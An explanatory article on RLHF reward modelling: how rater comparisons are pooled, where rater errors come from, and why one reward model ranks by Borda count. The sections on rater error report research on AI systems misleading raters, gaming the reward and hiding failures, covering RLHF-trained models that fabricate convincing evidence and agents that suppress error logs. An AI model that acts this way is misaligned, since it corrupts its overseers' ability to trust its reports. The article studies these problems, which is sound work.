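# Combining learned models of human preferences without copying their errors

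## From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its answers. Developers fit a reward model to records of people's choices. This function gives any response a score meant to predict what people would prefer. The AI model being trained is called the policy, and is treated as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Training shifts that distribution towards responses that score well. Developers use RLHF because many qualities of a good answer, such as tact, are hard to define in advance but fairly easy for people to recognise.

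A single score has to represent the preferences of many people. They disagree with one another, sometimes choose badly, and have seen only a tiny part of what the policy could write. Combining many judgments, or many reward models, removes some of the resulting errors and leaves others unchanged, depending on where each error came from.

The modern form of the method dates from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games by having people choose between clips of the agents' play. Ouyang and colleagues established the standard recipe for language models in 2022 with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that followed users' instructions. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it used roughly 10,000 examples of good answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for the last stage of training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the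 same methods, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data.

### Collecting the comparisons

Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. This model, before preference training, is called the reference policy. Developers then sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better.

In an example from Lambert, a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. A blunt reply says they will be fine and tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warm reply acknowledges the stress, suggests one practice run and one or two points to get across, and then tells them to rest. A preference comparison records which of these replies a person chose, but not why they chose it or how much they cared.

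*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives two reasons for asking people to compare answers instead of writing ideal ones. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing a perfect one, and for qualities such as politeness or tone there is no single correct answer to imitate. The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. One participant asked who the president of South Africa was, and preferred an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to one naming Jacob Zuma. That comparison has a right answer, but it enters the data in the same format as the choice between the blunt and the warm reply, which arguably has none.

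Developers can collect comparisons once and train on that fixed set, or keep collecting them as the policy changes. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls these offline and online RLHF. The offline version is cheaper, but it compares responses from an earlier model, which may be quite different from those the trained policy writes.

### Fitting the reward model

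Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose that a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some utility $u(x,y)$, a number for how good it is. The chance that a person chooses response $a$ over response $b$ is then the logistic function of the difference in utilities:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(u(x,a)-u(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

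If the two replies are equally good, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A utility gap of 1 gives the better reply a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. So people choose the worse reply fairly often when the two are close in utility and rarely when they are far apart.

Some people choose more consistently than others. To allow for this, researchers multiply the utility gap by a number β, the choice sharpness. At a gap of 1, a person with β = 3 chooses the better reply 95% of the time, while a person with β = 0.2 does so 55% of the time. The standard recipe uses the same formula, with the same β, for all raters.

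The reward model itself is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. The old layer predicted the next word; the new one outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. Given $n$ comparisons, with $y_i^{+}$ the chosen response and $y_i^{-}$ the rejected one, training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{+})-r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big).$$

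The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the choices people made. The loss on a comparison is 0.31 if the chosen reply scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the two score the same, and 1.31 if the chosen reply scores 1 point lower. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 points to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 7 has no meaning on its own.

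Suppose that 100 people compare the two replies to the nervous speaker and 73 choose the warm one. The loss is lowest when the warm reply scores about 1 point higher. The fitted gap is the same whether, for example, all 100 people mildly prefer warmth and some of them chose carelessly, or 73 firmly want warmth and 27 just as firmly want bluntness.

The formula is usually read as the first story, with one shared preference and some noise around it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when people really do disagree, fitting a reward model both estimates preferences statistically and settles the disagreement, in effect acting as a voting rule. Under idealised conditions, it ranks responses by their Borda count, the average rate at which each beats the others. A development team may use this rule without having chosen it or even noticed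 it.

### Training the policy

In the last stage, the policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Early systems mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update.

Maximising the score alone would be risky, because the reward model is only an approximation and the policy can end up exploiting its weaknesses. The standard objective is therefore expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

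$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

KL divergence is the standard measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over responses that the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference policy. It is zero if training has changed nothing. The weight τ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

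The objective has an exact solution, at least on paper, for a policy that can take any form:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

In this formula, the effect of a difference in reward depends heavily on τ. Suppose that the reference policy is equally likely to write the blunt reply and the warm one, and that the reward model scores the warm one 0.2 points higher. With τ = 1, the trained policy favours the warm reply by 55 to 45. With τ = 0.05, the split is 98 to 2. If the 0.2 points came from an error in the reward model, that error barely affects the policy at τ = 1 but decides nearly every reply at τ = 0.05. Halpern and colleagues make the same point about pooling, where errors that look minor in the reward can become large in the policy.

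A higher τ limits the damage, but it holds back real improvements as much as mistaken changes, because the penalty depends only on distance.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023 as a way to train the policy without a separate reward model. DPO solves the formula above for the reward, so the difference in reward between two responses can be calculated from the policy's probabilities relative to those of the reference policy. Developers then fit the policy directly to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, so DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions about how people choose.

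### What people still judge

Human comparisons no longer dominate this kind of training as they did in 2022. Lambert now describes RLHF as "just one piece of post-training", the methods developers apply after a model has learned from large amounts of text. Much of the recent growth has been in verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests, and the result serves as the reward. When such checks cover everything, developers can drop RLHF altogether. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the Mellum 2 models were trained without RLHF because every training prompt had a programmatic check and noise in a learned reward model could have dominated the training signal.

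Programs can check only part of what most general assistants do, and none can settle which reply better helps a nervous speaker. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a training run that uses both kinds of reward, sending each sample to a verifier or a reward model depending on the task. NVIDIA also trains a separate "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF and with newly collected preference data, and distils it into the final model along with teachers for reasoning, vision and work with software tools. The alignment teacher gets 20% of the prompts in the first stage of distillation and 30% in the second. These figures roughly indicate preference training's share of one current recipe, but not how much it affects the model's behaviour.

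Many reward models are now generative, meaning that a language model writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two replies before scoring them. These models can still be trained on the same kind of preference data as earlier ones. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trains one on an existing preference dataset called HelpSteer3, synthetic safety data, and part of a collection of 140,000 human preferences from Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same mixture. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) trains its generative reward model on preference pairs, still using a loss of the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss.

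AI feedback replaces the human rater with a language model. Liu and colleagues report that it can match human feedback on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue at a much lower cost. However, the language model's biases then shape the reward, and many systems keep some human labels as an anchor. Other systems use human judgments less directly. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used a reward model that others had published and collected no new labels, so it inherited any mistakes made in building that model.

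### Two operations with one name

Researchers use "aggregation" for two different steps. The first, pooling, combines many people's judgments into one reward model. This happens inside the loss function, even if developers don't think of it as a decision. The second combines several reward models into one score. In the simplest case, developers fit $M$ reward models, called an ensemble, and train the policy on their average, $\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} r_m(x,y)$, to make it less sensitive to the quirks of any one model.

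In an ensemble of five reward models fitted to the same comparisons, each model pools the same raters' preferences in the same way. Averaging the models may well cancel random errors from fitting, but it gives the 27 people who wanted a blunt reply no more influence than they had in each model. Giving them more would require a change in pooling.

### Where the errors come from

Four sources of error matter for what follows, and the nervous speaker can illustrate all of them.

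Raters make mistakes. A rater working quickly might choose the warm reply because it is longer and looks more thorough, even though they would have found the blunt one more useful with more thought.

Pooling comparisons from people who disagree can cause problems even if every rater always picks the reply they prefer. If 60 of 100 people prefer a warm reply and 40 prefer a blunt one, a single reward model will score the warm reply higher for all 100, and a policy strongly optimised for that score will hardly ever write the blunt one.

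The reward model can also fail outside its training data. Halpern and colleagues distinguish three ways in which it has to generalise: to new responses, new prompts and new people. A warm reply that pleased the original raters might strike users in another country as condescending. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that prompts from outside the reward model's data often made RLHF unstable and sometimes made it collapse. Keeping mathematics prompts in the RLHF stage, where the reward model judged answers less reliably than a program, also lowered the score on AIME25, a test of competition mathematics, by 2%. The engineers removed those prompts and used the verifiers for mathematics instead.

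Finally, optimisation amplifies the reward model's errors. If the reward model scores sympathetic phrases slightly too high, the policy may learn to open every reply with them, even when someone only asked how to convert a file. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons offers limited protection, because the policy moves towards responses that were rare or absent in those comparisons. Liu and colleagues list the typical symptoms as repetition, excessive length and exaggerated style, all of which can score well with the reward model but badly with people. When the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls, researchers call this overoptimisation.

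## Mistakes in human comparisons and why the data alone cannot reveal them

The 27 of 100 raters who chose the blunt reply to the nervous speaker may have had different reasons, but the fitted reward model treats their choices alike. Whether this matters depends on the reasons, because adding raters cancels out some kinds of error but not others.

### Four reasons for an unexpected choice

People can make random mistakes. According to *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024), which draws on research into recommendation systems, the same person may rate the same item differently when asked again. People are most consistent about very good and very bad items and least consistent about those in between. The Bradley-Terry model predicts roughly this pattern.

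Systematic bias pushes many people in the same direction. A rater comparing two accounts of a historical event may choose the false one because it reads more smoothly. The same framework attributes this to the halo effect, in which one good quality makes people assume others.

Missing information can mislead even a careful, unbiased rater. Someone who compares two summaries of a contract but has time to read only its first page may choose the summary that leaves out a penalty clause on page nine.

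Finally, raters may disagree because their preferences differ. A rater who wants blunt advice and chooses the blunt reply has made no mistake, even if 73 others chose differently.

### What makes a choice a mistake

To call a choice a mistake, researchers need a standard other than the choice itself. Facts are the least controversial standard, and they settle cases like the question about South Africa's president. But some factual questions have more than one defensible answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which people may date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

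Another standard is the rater's own informed view, which is what they would choose with more time and better information. By this standard, the rater who picked the warm reply only because it looked thorough made a mistake. But nobody observes informed views directly, and some theorists doubt that hasty choices are mistakes, because they see many apparent biases as sensible ways to save mental effort. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reply that this idea would be extremely difficult to apply and that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

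Developers can also write a guideline and count departures from it as errors. This gives clear answers where the guideline is clear, but it counts a rater's disagreement with the developer as a mistake. Chua and colleagues object more generally to treating disagreement as noise around a single correct preference.

Most of the experiments below check people's judgments against facts, so they provide much stronger evidence about whether people miss false statements than about whether people misjudge tone or tact.

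### Confident tone and length

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. The researchers instructed several language models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable, and hid these instructions from the raters. They also varied the complexity of the language. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and separate groups rated overall quality and assertiveness. The experiment covered 1,500 answers and 7,200 annotations. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

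Crowdworkers underreported factual errors, more so in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and claimed less, but crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more.

Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality, at 0.68. That correlation is hard to interpret, since a good answer may warrant a confident tone. The hidden instructions provide better evidence because the researchers used them to change the tone. However, the researchers estimated the true error rates from their own annotations, and they knew what they were testing.

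An earlier experiment in the same paper, on 900 answers, found a halo effect. Raters sometimes saw an answer that the model had written for a different question. They marked these answers down for factual errors and for self-contradiction, even though being off topic doesn't make an answer less factual and the instructions asked them to judge factuality in absolute terms. When the researchers compared overall scores with specific errors, refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

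The evidence on length is harder to interpret. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this to a verbose, chatty style, but the two sets of answers differed in much more than length. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a result from Singhal and colleagues in which a language model trained on a reward model fitted to Stack Exchange upvotes wrote long responses of lower quality. The language model had clearly learned to gain reward through length, but this doesn't show whether voters overvalued length or the reward model exaggerated a reasonable preference for detail. To find out, researchers would have to vary length while keeping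 the content fixed.

### Raters misled by a trained model

People's error rates also depend on which model they are judging. Wen and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong answers from small language models before and after RLHF. In a reading task, 35 people hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, and could see the model's argument for one of the answers. In a programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions.

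After training, people approved of the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, while the answers were hardly more correct. People also accepted far more of the wrong ones:

| Task and reward used in training | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading, with a reward model fitted to human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
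| Reading, with a reward model fitted to general preference data | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, though it often failed the rater's first test.

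Fluri, Chandna and Carroll later examined the code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), dispute that this was ordinary RLHF. They report that the reward models in the reading task were never given the passage, so they could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it. The policy was given so little of the passage that GPT-4o judged about 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. When they gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, the newer model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

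A second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original authors. They argue that withholding the passage was realistic, because people with only a few minutes cannot check a long document either, and that many companies still lack the computing power to train on long texts.

Even if the critique is right, people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. But RLHF might produce such answers less often if the reward model had the information to check them. The reading results look more like a consequence of missing information than of approval-seeking in general. In programming, cut-off text affected about a third of the prompts, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

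### Raters who see only part of what the AI did

Even raters who reason well can make mistakes when they lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI agent that installs software and a rater who reads its log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent never attempted it or tried, failed and hid the error.

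Suppose a rater values a visible failure at −4, a hidden failure at −5, and no attempt at 0. When the rater sees an empty log, they think there is a 20% chance that it hides a failure and an 80% chance that nothing was attempted. The empty log therefore has an expected value of 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1, so the rater prefers it to an error message at −4. A reward model fitted to such choices scores hiding a failure 3 points above reporting it, although hiding it is actually 1 point worse. The rater would prefer the error message only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above 80%.

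Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy scores better with raters by making them overestimate its performance more. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the policy gives up real performance to avoid looking worse than it is. An agent might print pages of unwanted detail because raters would otherwise suspect that it had skipped a step. Lang and colleagues prove that when what happened fully determines what raters see, a policy that looks best to raters but isn't truly the best must show at least one of these problems.

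The proof assumes a rater who weighs the possibilities and then chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula. The authors call this assumption optimistic because real raters are likely to do at least as badly. *RLHS* (2025) extends the argument to things that raters cannot predict, such as whether advice will turn out well. This is one reason to ask for ratings after the outcome is known.

### Adding more raters

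Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 makes the best case for asking more people. Suppose that 101 raters judge a comparison with one right answer, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{101-k}.$$

If each rater is independently correct with probability $p = 0.6$, the majority is correct 65% of the time with three raters, 75% with 11 and about 98% with 101. At $p = 0.4$, adding raters makes the majority less accurate, and with 101 raters it is correct only about 2% of the time.

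The 40% case is realistic for some comparisons. In the reading task, people accepted at least 65% of the trained models' wrong answers. If each rater independently had a 65% chance of accepting each wrong answer, a majority vote of 101 raters would reject only about one in a thousand.

An average accuracy above 50% doesn't rule this out. Suppose that raters are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of comparisons, but only 20% of the time on the rest, where they must choose between a confident false answer and a cautious true one. Their average accuracy is still 60%. If they were right 60% of the time on every comparison, a majority vote of 101 raters would be right about 98% of the time. Instead, the majority gets nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second group wrong, so its accuracy is about 80%, and adding more raters will never raise it above that.

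A reward model has the same problem as a majority vote. If 40% of people choose the better reply, the Bradley-Terry fit scores that reply about 0.41 points below the worse one. Increasing the number of raters from 101 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the 40% from about 5 percentage points to about half a percentage point, which makes the wrong score more precise but does not correct it.

### Same behaviour, opposite preferences

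The examples so far have assumed that someone knows which answer is right. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observing more behaviour cannot replace this knowledge, because no amount of observation would let an algorithm work out both what people want and where they go wrong.

They describe a person using two parts. A reward function $R$ represents what the person wants. A planner $p$ represents how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and limitation. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $p(R)$. Now define an opposite planner, $-p$, which does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. It follows that

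$$(-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

A strong chess player who wants to win makes the same moves as one who wants to lose but always chooses as if trying to win. Even an observer who watches every game can't tell which player wants to win.

The same symmetry appears in preference comparisons. The chance of choosing $a$ over $b$ depends on β times the utility gap, so reversing the signs of both doesn't change any choice probability. Comparisons alone therefore cannot distinguish a rater who values warmth and chooses sensibly from one who hates warmth and reliably chooses what they hate.

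If the planner could be anything, any reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy an AI follows, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour probably won't reveal their goals and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Adding a minus sign to both gives the opposite pair, which produces the same behaviour and needs only a few extra symbols. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, or that they want to do exactly what they do and so never make a mistake. A program can build either explanation directly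 from the behaviour. A realistic account of the person's goals and biases has to reproduce the same behaviour and contain much more, so it will probably be longer.

This part of the argument is only semi-formal. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible explanation could be the shortest. The claim covers only "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition. The symmetry doesn't depend on the language.

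### How far modest assumptions go

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences takes "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, which observation cannot supply. These assumptions may be modest. Reward modelling already assumes that β is positive, so that people choose the option they value more more often than the one they value less. This rules out a rater who reliably chooses what they hate. Lang and colleagues restate a result by Skalse and colleagues that if people choose exactly by the Bradley-Terry formula with a known β, unlimited comparisons determine every utility up to an added constant, because each choice rate corresponds to exactly one utility gap.

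When raters share a bias, their comparisons alone don't reveal it. Suppose that 73% of raters choose the warmer of two replies, so the fitted model scores it 1 point higher. The warm reply might be 1 point better, with no bias. The two might be equally good, with the warm one gaining 1 point for looking thorough. Or the warm reply might be 1 point worse and gain 2 points for looking thorough. All three cases would produce the same 73%. If developers assume that length has no value in itself, and have comparisons in which only length varies, they can estimate how much length raises the score and subtract that amount. But some people do want more detail, and developers can't determine from the comparisons how much of the increase to remove.

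Specifying particular errors in advance works better than assuming that all errors are random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues, who modelled biases such as short-sighted planning and inferred them together with people's preferences. When people repeated the same mistake, assuming only random noise had produced wrong inferences about their preferences.

Lang and colleagues tested a more demanding assumption in simulation by telling the learning algorithm exactly what the rater believed on seeing each log. In four cases based on software installation, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The informed algorithm found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. In the remaining case, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so even unlimited data on the rater's choices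 couldn't show how much the rater minded suppression. When choices do contain enough information, the paper proves that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler correction for some cases, which is to limit the reward model's input during training to what the rater saw. Developers need to know what was on the rater's screen, but don't have to specify the rater's beliefs. The proposal applies when the model understands the visible material no better than the rater does.

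Modest assumptions can therefore be enough when they describe the right error and the comparisons vary in a way that exposes it. Support for these assumptions has to come from outside the comparisons, such as from checked facts or experiments that vary tone. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that people already share many of the assumptions needed.

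### Estimating which raters to trust

Dawid and Skene proposed a practical version of this approach in 1979. Their method estimates the right answers and the raters' reliability together. It can start with the majority answer to each question, estimate how often each rater matches those answers, and then recompute the answers, giving more weight to the more reliable raters. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle.

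In a simple version with two possible answers, a rater with accuracy $q$ gets a weight of $\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, which slightly outweighs five agreeing raters who are each right 60% of the time and get 0.41 each. The method has the same symmetry as the chess example, because reversing every inferred answer and replacing every accuracy $q$ with $1-q$ would fit the data equally well. Users choose between the two solutions by assuming that raters are better than chance on the whole.

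The method also assumes that raters' errors are independent once the right answer is known. Suppose Ana and Ben always choose the longer reply, which is correct 70% of the time, while Chloe checks the facts and is always right. Ana and Ben always agree with each other, and Chloe disagrees with them 30% of the time. The best-fitting explanation reverses their accuracies, rating Ana and Ben 100% accurate and Chloe 70%.

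A model that assumes one right answer per prompt treats honest disagreement as error. Suppose that 60 people always choose warm replies and 40 always choose blunt ones. The model will classify the 40 as reliably wrong. It will estimate their accuracy at below 50% and give them negative weight, so their votes for bluntness will count as evidence for warmth.

Chen and colleagues combined rater reliability with the Bradley-Terry model in 2013. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives each rater a probability of reporting the shared preference instead of its reverse. A reward model could be fitted the same way, but it would inherit both problems. Standard RLHF uses one β for everyone, so it doesn't estimate reliability. This avoids discounting dissenters, but gives careless raters as much influence as careful ones.

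In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy suggested a different way to find a knowledgeable minority. Under their "surprisingly popular" rule, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the rule selects the answer that is more common than predicted. In their example, many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that it is Harrisburg also tend to know that others will get it wrong.

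Suppose that 60 of 100 raters choose a confident false answer and expect 80% of people to agree with them. The other 40 choose the true answer but expect 70% of people to choose the false one. On average, raters predict that 24% will choose the true answer. Its actual share is 40%, so the rule selects it even though most raters chose the false one. Weighting raters by their agreement with the majority would have selected the false answer.

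The rule depends on the minority knowing something that the majority doesn't, including how the majority is likely to answer. It fails if everyone shares the mistake, and it can also fail on matters of taste. If people expect 25% of others to prefer blunt advice and 40% do, the rule selects bluntness, although the only mistake was in the predictions. Ordinary preference comparisons don't include predictions about other people, so developers can't apply the rule to existing datasets without collecting more answers.

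### Prompts with several acceptable answers

All of these methods are designed to find one right answer. Chua and colleagues tested whether that is reasonable by letting people accept as many responses as they liked. Twenty Malaysian participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts on subjects such as language, religion and work, with three participants per prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three participants, so choosing a single winner would discard a response that most of them accepted.

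The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses that a majority accepted. On a stricter test, 21.5% of prompts had several responses that all three participants accepted, compared with about 18% expected by chance. These counts alone can't show whether the accepted responses reflect different but reasonable points of view or lenient raters.

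The participants' written reasons are more informative. On the use of Malay in private companies, for example, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer about corporate practice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business norms. A preference comparison would force participants to choose between these answers, and could make the rejected one look worse than they thought it was.

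The distinction matters most when people differ in what they can accept. The comparisons could show the same 60–40 split in favor of the warm reply whether everyone finds both replies acceptable or 40 of 100 people find only the blunt one useful. A policy that always writes the warm reply does little harm in the first case, but in the second it leaves those 40 people without a useful reply every time.

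## What one reward model learns from people who disagree

Fitting one reward model to the preferences of people who disagree amounts to ranking the options by Borda count, a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* and showed that the resulting ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility.

### Hidden context

The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. The most obvious example is the rater's identity. Others are the instructions the rater followed, the date (if tastes change with the season), and momentary slips that make someone pick the reply they like less. The term covers both honest disagreement and error.

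In the paper's model, a response $a$ has utility $u(a,z)$ for a person in hidden context $z$, and that person always chooses the response with the higher utility. The comparisons show only the share of choices across all contexts, with ties counting half:

$$p(a,b)=\Pr_z\big[u(a,z)>u(b,z)\big].$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical company whose AI assistant helps students apply to US colleges. The company asks its customers which replies they prefer. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the assistant to mention it less often. Most users benefit slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to afford college. This happens without any rater making a mistake, because income affected the choices and the reward model had no data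 on it.

### Why the scores follow Borda count

The theorem assumes that raters compare every pair of responses equally often, that the data are unlimited, and that the reward model can give each response any score. With $N$ possible responses, the Borda count of $a$ is its average win rate, counting a comparison with itself as half a win:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}p(a,c).$$

At the best fit, no small change to the score $r(a)$ can reduce the Bradley-Terry loss. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

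$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\mathrm{BC}(a).$$

The left side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for $a$. It rises with $r(a)$, and the average is over the same set of alternatives for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The theorem determines only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them.

For any one person, a response's win rate is its percentile rank, meaning the share of responses that the person likes less. The Borda count averages these ranks over everyone, so someone who badly needs a response can't add more to its score than someone who ranks it first by a slight preference.

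Suppose, with made-up numbers for the Pell Grant case, that the 80% of users with high incomes would rank information about the grant above only 30% of other content, while the 20% with low incomes would rank it above everything. Its Borda count is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44. An essay-writing tip that everyone ranks in the middle gets 0.5, so the reward model scores the tip higher. But if the grant information gives each high-income user 1 unit less utility than the tip and each low-income user 20 units more, it is better on average by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units.

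Borda count can also overrule a majority. In another of the paper's examples, response $a$ gives 60% of people a utility of 10 and everyone else 0. Response $b$ gives 90% of people 3 and the rest 1, and response $c$ gives everyone 2. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. A 60% majority prefers $a$ to each of the others, while 90% prefer $b$ to $c$. Averaged over its two comparisons, $a$ wins 60% of the time and $b$ wins 65%, so the reward model scores $b$ highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head.

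The ranking of $a$ and $b$ depends on $c$. If raters compared only $a$ with $b$, $a$ would score higher. Halpern and colleagues make this dependence explicit by defining Borda count relative to the distribution the responses are sampled from. In the example, $b$ overtakes $a$ once $c$ makes up more than a quarter of the sampled responses. A developer who samples from a weaker model, and so collects more responses like $c$, could reverse the order of the two better responses without any rater changing their mind.

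Pooling does preserve unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, then anyone who prefers $b$ to some third response also prefers $a$ to that response, so $a$ has the higher Borda count. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds on this property to learn safety preferences that a crowd shares even when its members want different things.

Real reward models don't fully meet the theorem's assumptions. They compute scores from a learned representation of the text, so two responses with the same representation get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which two-thirds of people prefer the first response to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. A coarse representation might treat the first and third as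 identical and so miss a real preference between them. A finer one separates all three, but no set of scores can match all three majority preferences, because they form a cycle. The three responses have the same Borda count, so the best fit scores them equally and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

Dong and colleagues conclude that richer representations reduce one kind of loss and increase another. On datasets about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, they often found the lowest total loss with representations of intermediate size. Limited data may explain part of that result, since a model with unlimited data could ignore features that didn't help.

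### When the ranking matches average utility

If people could report their utilities as numbers, least-squares regression would recover the average utility of each response, whatever the hidden context. Recovering even the ranking of these averages from comparisons requires extra conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons recover the ranking if individual deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response, and a mild technical condition holds.

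Hurried raters who make random errors of similar size on every reply roughly meet this condition. The Pell Grant case does not, because people's utilities vary far more for grant information than for essay tips. Stable tastes also violate it, because someone who values warmth more than average does so in every warm reply, which means their deviations aren't independent.

No other way of analysing the same comparisons would solve the problem in general, as an example with two responses proves. Everyone gets 0 from response $a$. In one population, half the people gain 3 from response $b$ and half lose 1, so $b$ is better by 1 on average. In another, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so $b$ is worse by 1 on average. Half the people choose $b$ in both populations, so an algorithm that receives only these comparisons must give the same answer for both and get the order wrong in at least one.

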